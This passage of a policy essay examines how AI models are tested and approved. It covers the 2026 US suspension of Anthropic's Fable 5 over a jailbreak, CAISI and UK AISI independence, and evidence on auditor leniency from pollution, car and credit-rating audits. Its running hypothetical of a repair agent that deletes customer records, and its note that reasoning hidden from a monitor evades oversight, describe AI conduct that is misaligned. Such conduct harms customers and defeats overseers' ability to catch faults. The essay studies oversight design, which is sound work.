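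Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Reuters saw his letter, and its story, published as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. The story cites an export control expert who said the department had never used this power before. Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use the models remotely and export rules do not control remote access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that Lutnick gave no details of the concern and that officials described the jailbreak only verbally.

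Lutnick signed the letter, and a US official told Axios that he did so at Trump's direction (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Transformer describes a contest for influence among Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders, in which Lutnick apparently had less sway. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

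Kessler also said that no other department had reviewed the decision and that none had to. Export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Lutnick had instead used a notice telling a single company that it needs a licence, a step that requires no sign-off from those departments. The administration could therefore stop a widely used product with fewer checks than it would apply to an ordinary export.

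Kessler's answer implies that CAISI's tests supported the block, but little evidence confirms this. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its evaluations had little influence on what happened. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers on attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards. The company says it had the government's explicit approval to release, but a source close to it told Axios only that officials had not objected. Nothing government testers found before 9 June prevented the release, and the new evidence on 12 June came from Amazon.

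The public evidence for the block is thin. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including older and smaller ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. Officials may have had classified grounds, and one told Axios that the government had run its own tests. If Anthropic's account is right, the block was a false refusal that lasted nearly three weeks.

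CAISI had more say in the models' return. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, the company made more, and agency heads then gradually approved them. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so the stricter standard inconveniences users every day.

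Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports instead that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, because testers who thought so highly of the old safeguards would have had little reason to demand further changes. A published assessment could settle the matter, but CAISI had stopped publishing, so its view of the year's most disputed model is known only from an anonymous official and the company it was testing.

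Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June but set conditions, according to Reuters (*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, techpartner.news). Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. He also wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A model can be safe without serving American interests, or serve them without being safe, so a British hospital deciding whether to rely on Fable would want to know which of the two the officials had checked.

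### The delay to GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, the same officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked the company to give the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. About 20 companies had access at first.

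CAISI did more testing while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI launched the model publicly two days later. A White House official disputed the source's description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided when to release their models.

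The official was formally right, but OpenAI had good reason to wait. Anthropic had just lost its best models after failing, in officials' view, to take a warning seriously. An administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the supposedly voluntary path in Executive Order 14409.

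For a few weeks, the US government came close to acting as an approver. CAISI did at least some of the testing, White House offices and the commerce secretary made the decisions, and the threat of export controls enforced them. Nobody published a standard, and outsiders do not know what CAISI found in GPT-5.6 or what result would have blocked the model's release.

Export controls govern who may use a model. The government could apply them to stop foreigners from using the model behind the repair agent, but they are not a natural way to set how many days the agent may work without an engineer.

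### What the government wants for itself

Governments buy AI, promote the companies that make it and compete with other states over it. Each of these interests could affect an institute's judgment.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government customer can respond when a company limits the use of its products. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and the administration set a six-month period for phasing out its tools across government. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were unresolved in May.

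In this dispute the government wanted AI to act with less human control than the developer would allow, although people usually expect a public approver to be the more cautious of the two. If the Pentagon had needed CAISI's consent to use a model in an autonomous weapon, CAISI's staff would have had to refuse their own government to block it, and the president could have replaced their director the same week. A private auditor would have more freedom to refuse, unless it also wanted defence contracts.

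It is uncertain whether the quarrel influenced the June block. An administration official complained to Axios, "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might simply be a better attitude from Anthropic. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. All of them spoke anonymously. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, which could suggest favouritism but also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI had shown officials its model for about a month beforehand and agreed to limit the release, while Anthropic had declined to pull a model already on sale.

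CAISI is also part of a department whose mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer's sources in Congress think this mission may conflict with testing for safety, and regulators in other industries have struggled with the same dual role. The wider administration has embraced the growth mission. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to the president and Wiles.

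Rivalry with China gives officials a reason to rush American models to market, but also a reason to keep the strongest ones out of foreign hands. CAISI tests Chinese models and has published a comparison of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American competitors. It may do this work honestly, but foreign governments have little reason to accept results from a tester that belongs to one of the rival countries.

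These interests did not consistently lead to leniency. Bessent and Cairncross pushed for model evaluations to give more weight to security, while Sacks warned that too much testing would slow companies down. An AI company therefore needed to know both CAISI's test results and who was winning the argument in the White House to predict how the government would treat its model.

### The British institute

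Ministers changed UK AISI's remit as easily as Lutnick changed CAISI's. In February 2025 Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the use of AI in fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Parliament did not vote on the change. In the same announcement the government described a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the British government is also a prospective customer of a company whose models it tests.

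The institute has grown closer to the security services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. People with these ties can tell the institute how real attackers work and get its findings to ministers quickly. But ministers may come to treat its reports as intelligence and keep them secret.

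UK AISI has more influence than its lack of legal powers suggests. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison probably overstates UK AISI's lead, since CAISI may have reported problems privately. Still, a company that publishes an institute's findings has an incentive to fix the vulnerabilities first.

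A government institute has little influence over decisions made in other countries. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British customers still lost access to the model when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. A British approval would be of little use if an American official could have the product withdrawn the next day.

Nothing like the removal of Burns or the halt to CAISI's reports has come to light in Britain, but the law does not prevent it. UK AISI's position is steadier because ministers have so far wanted it to do well, because it has a bigger budget, and perhaps because there is no big British developer for the government to quarrel with. A new government could quickly undo much of this.

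### Does closeness to power help?

Some people would welcome a closer tie between CAISI and the White House because it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. Britain's institute, which has an adviser to the prime minister on its staff, has a larger budget than CAISI, and this gives the argument some support. An obscure office in a standards agency is easy to ignore, and Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Access to decision-makers may therefore be the only influence it can get.

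The American record in 2026 is less encouraging, because CAISI became less prominent as the White House took more interest in AI testing. A national security memorandum in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI, according to the Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reported that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. CAISI's one recent gain was modest: the loan from a fund that the executive branch runs. CAISI could still become more prominent, since it was reportedly due to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary testing standards.

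Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes these institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to the secrecy. He argues that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain their decisions publicly. Leung's position in Britain suggests that an institute can advise the head of government while continuing to publish. CAISI gave up its public voice before gaining much influence in return.

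### Would a statute, a fixed term or a separate agency help?

A founding statute for CAISI has support from both parties and, on the record, from Kratsios. Obernolte argues that it is unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present work into law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do similar work a little better. A president could no longer abolish CAISI or replace its mission by announcement, which might help it recruit.

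A statute would have made little difference in 2026. The White House could still have removed Burns, and Cairncross could still have halted the reports unless the statute required their publication. Lutnick could still have ignored CAISI's results. A statute could also do harm by fixing a narrow mandate. If Congress adopted Kratsios's preference for standards work, a later president who wanted CAISI to judge agents would have to ask Congress to change the law.

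A fixed term for the director, with dismissal allowed only for misconduct or neglect, would address Burns's case directly, but it is doubtful that American courts would uphold it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court took up Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, whose founding law lets a president remove commissioners only for cause. In September 2025 the Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case. At the hearing that December, most of the justices seemed sympathetic to the president, whose lawyers asked them to overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 ruling that had protected such commissioners.

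That case concerns commissions with several members. The Court had already held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal at will. A lone director of an independent AI agency with power over companies would be in the same position, whatever protection commissioners have. The Court has left more room to protect lower-ranking officials with narrow duties, and it has treated the Federal Reserve as a special case. A CAISI director who only ran tests inside NIST might therefore keep a protected term, while one who could refuse permission for an AI agent probably could not, despite needing the protection more.

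A fixed term would not have kept Fall from resigning either, or obliged the administration to appoint a permanent successor.

Moving CAISI would change which interests put pressure on it. The Great American AI Act draft would take it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote growth. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments instead. The War Department, formerly Defense, blacklisted Anthropic, its supplier, for refusing to loosen the company's limits. The State Department manages rivalry with other countries, and the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A standalone agency would avoid these conflicts but not White House oversight, since Trump ordered independent regulators in February 2025 to submit their significant rules for White House review.

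Britain could insulate its institute more easily, because no constitutional limit of this kind stops Parliament from giving a public body's head a fixed term. The arm's-length body that Kyle promised would have been a first step. A later Parliament could repeal the protection, but only openly.

Complete insulation from politics would be a mistake. Someone who can switch off a product used by hundreds of millions of people should answer to voters, and the judges who favour presidential control make a version of this argument. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process based on technical facts. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to Kessler that the administration increasingly acts through private letters to individual companies when it should use public rules that apply to everyone.

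A narrower reform would answer that complaint without depending on how the Court treats dismissals. Congress could require the commerce secretary to publish CAISI's findings, with dangerous details removed, whenever the government restricts an AI system or lifts a restriction. Under that rule, Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June, but he would have had to publish his own testers' findings at the same time.

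## What happens when auditors are paid by, and compete for, the companies they judge?

A commerce secretary cannot dismiss the head of a private audit firm, but the firm can lose clients. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. Nobody appears to have measured how much this distorts the judgment of AI auditors. Researchers have measured the distortion in audits of factory pollution and car exhaust by comparing official results with separate readings. Private auditors in both fields passed many cases that they should have failed. Studies of car testing and credit ratings also found more lenient results where auditors had more competitors. The pollution researchers also tested a remedy, which eliminated most of the false reports.

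### The income an honest auditor gives up

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives economists' standard account of why auditors depend on their clients. An auditor spends a lot in the first year learning how a client works. After that, it can do the job more cheaply than a newcomer, so it can charge more than its costs for as long as the client stays. An auditor that reports a fault therefore risks losing the client and the profit from all the later years, which can be far more than this year's fee.

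The same reasoning can also give auditors an incentive to be honest. An auditor with many clients has a lot to lose if it hides a fault for one of them, because the others may leave when they find out. DeAngelo treated the income from other clients as a kind of bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. She therefore expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones.

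Suppose an audit firm tests the agent that repairs an online service and sees it delete customer records. Each of the firm's clients is worth $1 million in future profit. If the firm reports the deletion, this client leaves. If the firm says nothing, it keeps the client, but it loses every client if anyone later discovers the omission. The table shows the firm's expected future profit in millions of dollars.

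| Number of equal clients | Reports the fault | Hides it, with a 10% chance of discovery | Hides it, with a 60% chance of discovery | Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 18 | 8 | 5% |
| 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 50% |

The firm with 20 clients does better by being honest even when discovery is unlikely, because it gives up $1 million to protect $19 million. The firm with two clients does better by hiding the fault unless discovery is more likely than not. In general, honesty is more profitable when the chance of discovery is greater than the client's share of the firm's future profit.

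These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If the two-client firm would lose its client only one time in four after a bad report, its threshold drops from 50% to 12.5%. If the client is certain to leave but a regulator would fine the firm $2 million for concealment, the threshold is 25%. If leniency would attract a third client, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

This calculation assumes that auditors know when they are misleading people. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors argued in 1997 and 2002 that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they want to. If so, fines would do little to prevent biased reports, because auditors who believe their own reports do not expect to be caught.

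### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of these factories hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants leaving the factory in air and water, and report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

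The rules were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off a firm whose reports proved inaccurate and could close a plant that submitted no report.

Even so, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the auditors, the factories and the board all said the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Auditors working at those prices were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

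Working with the board, the researchers took the 473 factories due for this kind of audit in two industrial regions and put a random half under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each factory an auditor by lottery, and the factory had to accept that firm. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited this class of factory, so they did not compete with the firms they checked.

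In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, measured by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Late in the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to some of those other factories to see how the old system performed. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

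The new rules cut these false passes by about 80% and removed nearly 70% of the gap between the pollution auditors reported and the pollution the colleges measured. Better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain the change, because firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. So incentives influenced these auditors far more than Bazerman's argument would suggest, though some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

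About six months after the last audit visits, a survey found that the factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the drop was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group increased this estimate. Capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

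The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was above ten times the limit.

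The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They doubt that any would have worked alone. If factories still chose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even under central payment. If nobody repeated the readings, auditors could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers as before. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because the pollution levels auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

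Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors if the scheme ran for longer than two years.

### Car inspections

Researchers have learned more about competition by studying exhaust tests on American cars. Many states require regular tests, and drivers choose which private garage does them. Drivers want to pass, and the public, which breathes the exhaust, has no say in the choice.

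*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that Californian drivers could generally give inspectors an incentive to help them pass. It compared inspections at private garages with roadside tests by state officials, who stopped and tested about 2,500 cars a year at random. Among similar cars, about 40% failed the officials' tests and about 20% failed at private garages, according to the summary in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001).

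Neither Hubbard nor the later New York study described below compared private garages with state-run testing stations. The roadside officials had no customers to keep and, because a failed roadside test carried no penalty, no angry drivers to face. A state-run station that issued real certificates would have faced those drivers, though it would not have lost income by failing them. Hubbard's comparison therefore shows that private inspectors were lenient, but not how strict a public approver would have been under pressure.

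Hubbard also worked out how much business a garage lost by honestly failing a car. At 29 firms in the area studied, about 70% of drivers whose cars had passed came back two years later, compared with 54% of those whose cars had failed. An independent garage that failed one extra car a month would eventually lose 5.6 inspections a month. Averaged over all 29 firms, the loss was about $47 in monthly profit. Garages could also earn money by repairing cars they had failed, but inspectors still helped cars pass.

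Two groups of garages were stricter, for reasons that fit the theory. When a warranty covered the repairs, new-car dealers failed cars as often as the officials did, since the driver had little reason to resent a failure. Chain stores and garages with many inspectors also failed more cars. Hubbard suggests this is because an inspector in a large workshop gains little personally when a customer returns.

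*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not undercut one another. On average, each additional rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate roughly 0.09 percentage points higher among cars of the same model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounted to about one extra pass for every hundred cars that would have failed. The first rival was associated with an increase about three times as large as this average.

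Bennett and colleagues give several reasons to think that competition caused the leniency. The garages that police forces, universities and utilities run for their own vehicles have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Nearby rivals increased leniency much more at new garages, most of which closed within two years, than at established ones, although new garages without rivals were stricter than average. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch garages when rivals were nearby, and competition made no clear difference to their results.

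The effect of competition also depended on the design of the test. New York's computerised test allowed more missing data on cars built before 2001, which made those cars easier to pass dishonestly. Competition raised pass rates for these older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Regulators told Bennett and colleagues that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had let Missouri hand its testing to private garages largely because the state was adopting a computerised test, which leaves inspectors less discretion.

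Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that competition caused the higher pass rates, because garages do not choose their locations at random. They estimate that the leniency let 39,000 failing cars through over four years, a small number next to 28 million tests. But the worst 1% of cars produce about 20% of emissions, so a few wrong passes can cause much of the harm. The same could be true of AI agents if most of the risk comes from the few that should never have passed.

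### Credit ratings and shopping for a good one

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on ratings when they buy bonds, but the company issuing the bond usually chooses and pays the rating agency. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business, and lawmakers and regulators repeatedly called for more competition.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies what happened as a third agency, Fitch, gained ground. Becker and Milbourn report that, as Fitch grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, matched bond yields less closely, and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. A bond's yield is the return investors demand, so it reflects the market's own estimate of the risk. The paper offers several possible explanations for these changes.

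Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that suggest commercial interests influenced the agencies' ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex mortgage securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency still gave investors the more generous opinion. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

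In ratings shopping, an issuer consults several credit rating agencies and hires the most generous one. This was easiest with complex securities, where an agency would tell the issuer how large a cushion against losses the top rating required. The cushion cost money, so issuers favoured the agency that required the smallest. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that the market in some sectors "actually penalizes quality" because it awards work this way.

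Shopping for an auditor inflates results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three audit firms has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the repair agent is safe, and their mistakes are unrelated. A company that hires one at random has a 20% chance of a false approval. A company that consults all three and publishes only the best report has a 49% chance, or 67% if it consults five. Customers would see one genuine report from a reputable firm and have no way of knowing about the others.

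Companies could no longer do this unnoticed if they had to disclose every assessor they consulted. Another remedy is to pay assessors before they reach a conclusion, as a 2008 agreement between New York attorney general Andrew Cuomo and the rating agencies required. An agency paid upfront has less reason to please the client on that job, but it may still want the next one.

### When reputation keeps auditors honest

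Defenders of private auditing argue that an auditor sells credibility, so a firm known to approve anything will soon have nothing to sell. Two studies cited by Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) support this. They found that auditors reported more conservatively when a client was large relative to the office handling the audit, which is the opposite of what we would expect if auditors went easy on clients they depended on for income. This is probably because a large client's collapse would do the office the most damage, through both lawsuits and bad press.

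Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from a companion paper that accurate auditors charged higher prices even in Gujarat. They expect reputation to work better in concentrated markets, where a few firms have more to protect, but add that recent American history suggests concentration does not reliably keep reports accurate without government oversight.

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it about $52 million, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. On DeAngelo's argument, a firm with so many other clients should have been hard to sway, but Andersen approved Enron accounts that proved to be false, and Andersen collapsed in 2002. Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and the partners who ran the audit than to the firm as a whole. Steven Wallman, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission,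 had warned in 1996 about offices and partners that depended on one client for a material share of their revenue.

Whether reputation helps depends mainly on whose good opinion the auditor needs. Californian garages had strong reputations among drivers, who returned to those that passed their cars, so competition for customers made emissions tests worse. Companies want a financial auditor that investors trust, and investors who lose money on false accounts can sue the auditor, so competition in that market rewards accuracy to some extent. Reputation protects the people who rely on a report if they can find out that it was wrong and penalize the auditor for the mistake.

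A company's choice of auditor can depend on what the audit is for. A company whose repair agent deletes records would want to find out before its customers do. For a confidential test, it might pay extra for a firm with better methods, and audit firms would then compete to find more faults. But if the company needs the report to satisfy a regulator or a customer, it has a reason to choose the firm that finds fewer. An audit firm that gives a developer excellent private advice could therefore still be a poor approver of its agents.

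### A few very large clients

Client dependence is worse in the market for auditing frontier AI, partly because there are very few potential clients. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and not all of them would hire the same firm. An auditor that served all six equally would match the six-client firm in the table, for which honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above 17%. For a specialist with only one or two developers as clients, the chance would have to be much higher.

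The table also assumes that a firm's other clients leave when they learn that it hid a fault. AI developers might stay, and others under the same commercial pressure could choose the firm because it is lenient. The firm's reputation would then protect the public only if someone else could punish the firm, such as a court, an insurer or a large customer that refuses to accept its reports.

An inaccurate audit is also less likely to be discovered than in Gujarat, where the colleges could measure the same chimney again. An agent may do serious damage only once in many long runs, and by then the company may have changed the model or its tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within weeks, so an auditor can easily defend itself by saying that the agent was safe when it was tested. Krywko reported that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit,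 which leaves auditors at least as much discretion as the inspectors who tested New York's older cars.

There is no official count of the firms qualified to do this work, but Desai explains why the number may be small. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers use them, while assurance professionals know how to assess a company's controls and evidence. Neither background is enough for every part of an AI audit. Desai also worries that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

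The studies of car tests and credit ratings suggest that developers would find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor when there are few. A developer with only two qualified firms to choose from cannot easily threaten to replace one. A government that encourages many new firms to enter could therefore get more capacity but also more leniency, especially since New York's newest car-testing garages responded most strongly to competition. When there are few firms, however, a regulator may hesitate to strike off a bad one if the others cannot take over its work.

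The large accounting and consulting firms depend least on any single developer for audit fees, because they have thousands of clients outside AI. But many also sell advice, software projects and staff training. Suppose the firm with 20 clients in the table sells one of them $9 million of profitable consulting as well as the $1 million audit. That client now provides about a third of the firm's future profit, so the chance of discovery needed to make honesty worthwhile rises from 5% to 34%. A little over half of what Enron paid Andersen was for work other than the audit.

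An auditor that consults may also have to criticise controls it helped to design, as Desai warned. American law has limited the services that financial auditors and rating agencies may sell to the companies they assess. No equivalent nationwide rule applies to AI auditors, and California's conflict-of-interest rule does not start until 2029.

A developer can also keep a strict auditor and limit what it examines. Desai describes an evaluator that finds a serious cybersecurity flaw, after which the developer disputes the finding or pushes for a narrower scope. If the developer succeeds, the report is accurate about what it covers but incomplete, and a ban on lenient auditors would not prevent the omission.

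The bans in Illinois and California on payment tied to the audit's result stop the crudest pressure on auditors. They don't remove the main pressure in DeAngelo's account, because the developer still decides whom to hire next year. A non-profit that takes no money from developers avoids this pressure on its income, but it may still fear losing access to their models.

### What AI auditing could copy from Gujarat

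Nobody seems to have tried the Gujarat reforms on AI auditors, so how well they would transfer can only be inferred. Central payment is probably the easiest to copy. A government could charge developers a levy and use it to pay auditors a fixed fee. The fee would have to cover the cost of testing, including the computing power for long runs. Publishing prices would also be worthwhile, because in Gujarat, fees below the cost of taking samples were an early sign that auditors were not taking them.

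Somebody other than the developer could also choose the auditor. California's registry will give the state a list from which it could pick auditors at random, although current law lets the developer choose. A lottery would be harder to run with only a few firms, some of which would lack the skills or have consulting ties to the developer. Changing auditors every year would also waste the time each one spends learning the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields an assignment could last longer than a year. An auditor appointed for a fixed term, such as three years, would not have to worry about renewal during it, as long as the developer had no say in who was appointed next.

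The EU comes closest to taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Its AI Office chooses any outside experts who evaluate a model for it, so the provider cannot pick a friendlier firm. However, the office uses this power for particular investigations, not for routine audits before a company gives an agent more freedom.

Repeating the tests would take more adaptation. UK AISI or CAISI could repeat them, as the engineering colleges did, since neither competes with audit firms for clients, but both would need legal access to the models. If there were only six developers, checking a fifth of the audits would mean checking about one a year, so it would make more sense to repeat a random selection of tests within every audit.

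Chance would make the results harder to interpret than pollution readings. Suppose the repair agent deletes customer records in 2% of its long runs. An honest auditor that tried 50 runs would see no deletions about 36% of the time. If the institute then repeated ten runs and saw a deletion, the auditor would wrongly look careless or dishonest. The institute would do better to keep a frozen copy of the agent, require the auditor to save a full log of every run, and check the report against the logs. That would catch an auditor that saw a deletion and left it out.

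Paying auditors for accuracy looks like the hardest part to transfer to AI audits. The colleges had an accepted way to measure smoke and waste water, but two competent teams could test the same AI agent differently and both be right. A bonus for agreeing with the institute would encourage auditors to copy its methods, along with their blind spots. It would also discourage private firms from competing on method, which is what makes them worth using.

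Copying the audit reforms exactly would not be enough without enforcement. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because an accurate report could lead the board to shut them down. Under California's law, a developer that receives an accurate and damning report on its repair agent can still let the agent work unsupervised.

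## Are evaluators working inside AI companies independent?

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with some of the access its staff have. Anthropic announced its scheme in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November. The best-known evaluator, the non-profit METR, charges nothing for the work, so it avoids the pressure that fees put on ordinary audit firms. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, decide what they may see, and can probably dismiss them, so the evaluators are only partly independent. How independent they are depends on the terms, and Anthropic's terms for METR are considerably freer than those OpenAI gave Apollo Research.

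OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, starting with GPT-4, the company gave outside teams early versions of its models to test by their own methods. Such teams see how a model behaves in their tests, but not how the company trained it or what it did when employees used it, and they cannot ask the engineers about their concerns.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made embedded evaluators the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised to do the same.

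### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

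Withholding customers' data and lawyers' advice is easy to defend, but withholding a model's architecture, or internal design, is harder to defend because it can matter for safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the written reasoning would catch less. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because its evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore decides when METR needs these details.

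The fear of leaks is reasonable. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target.

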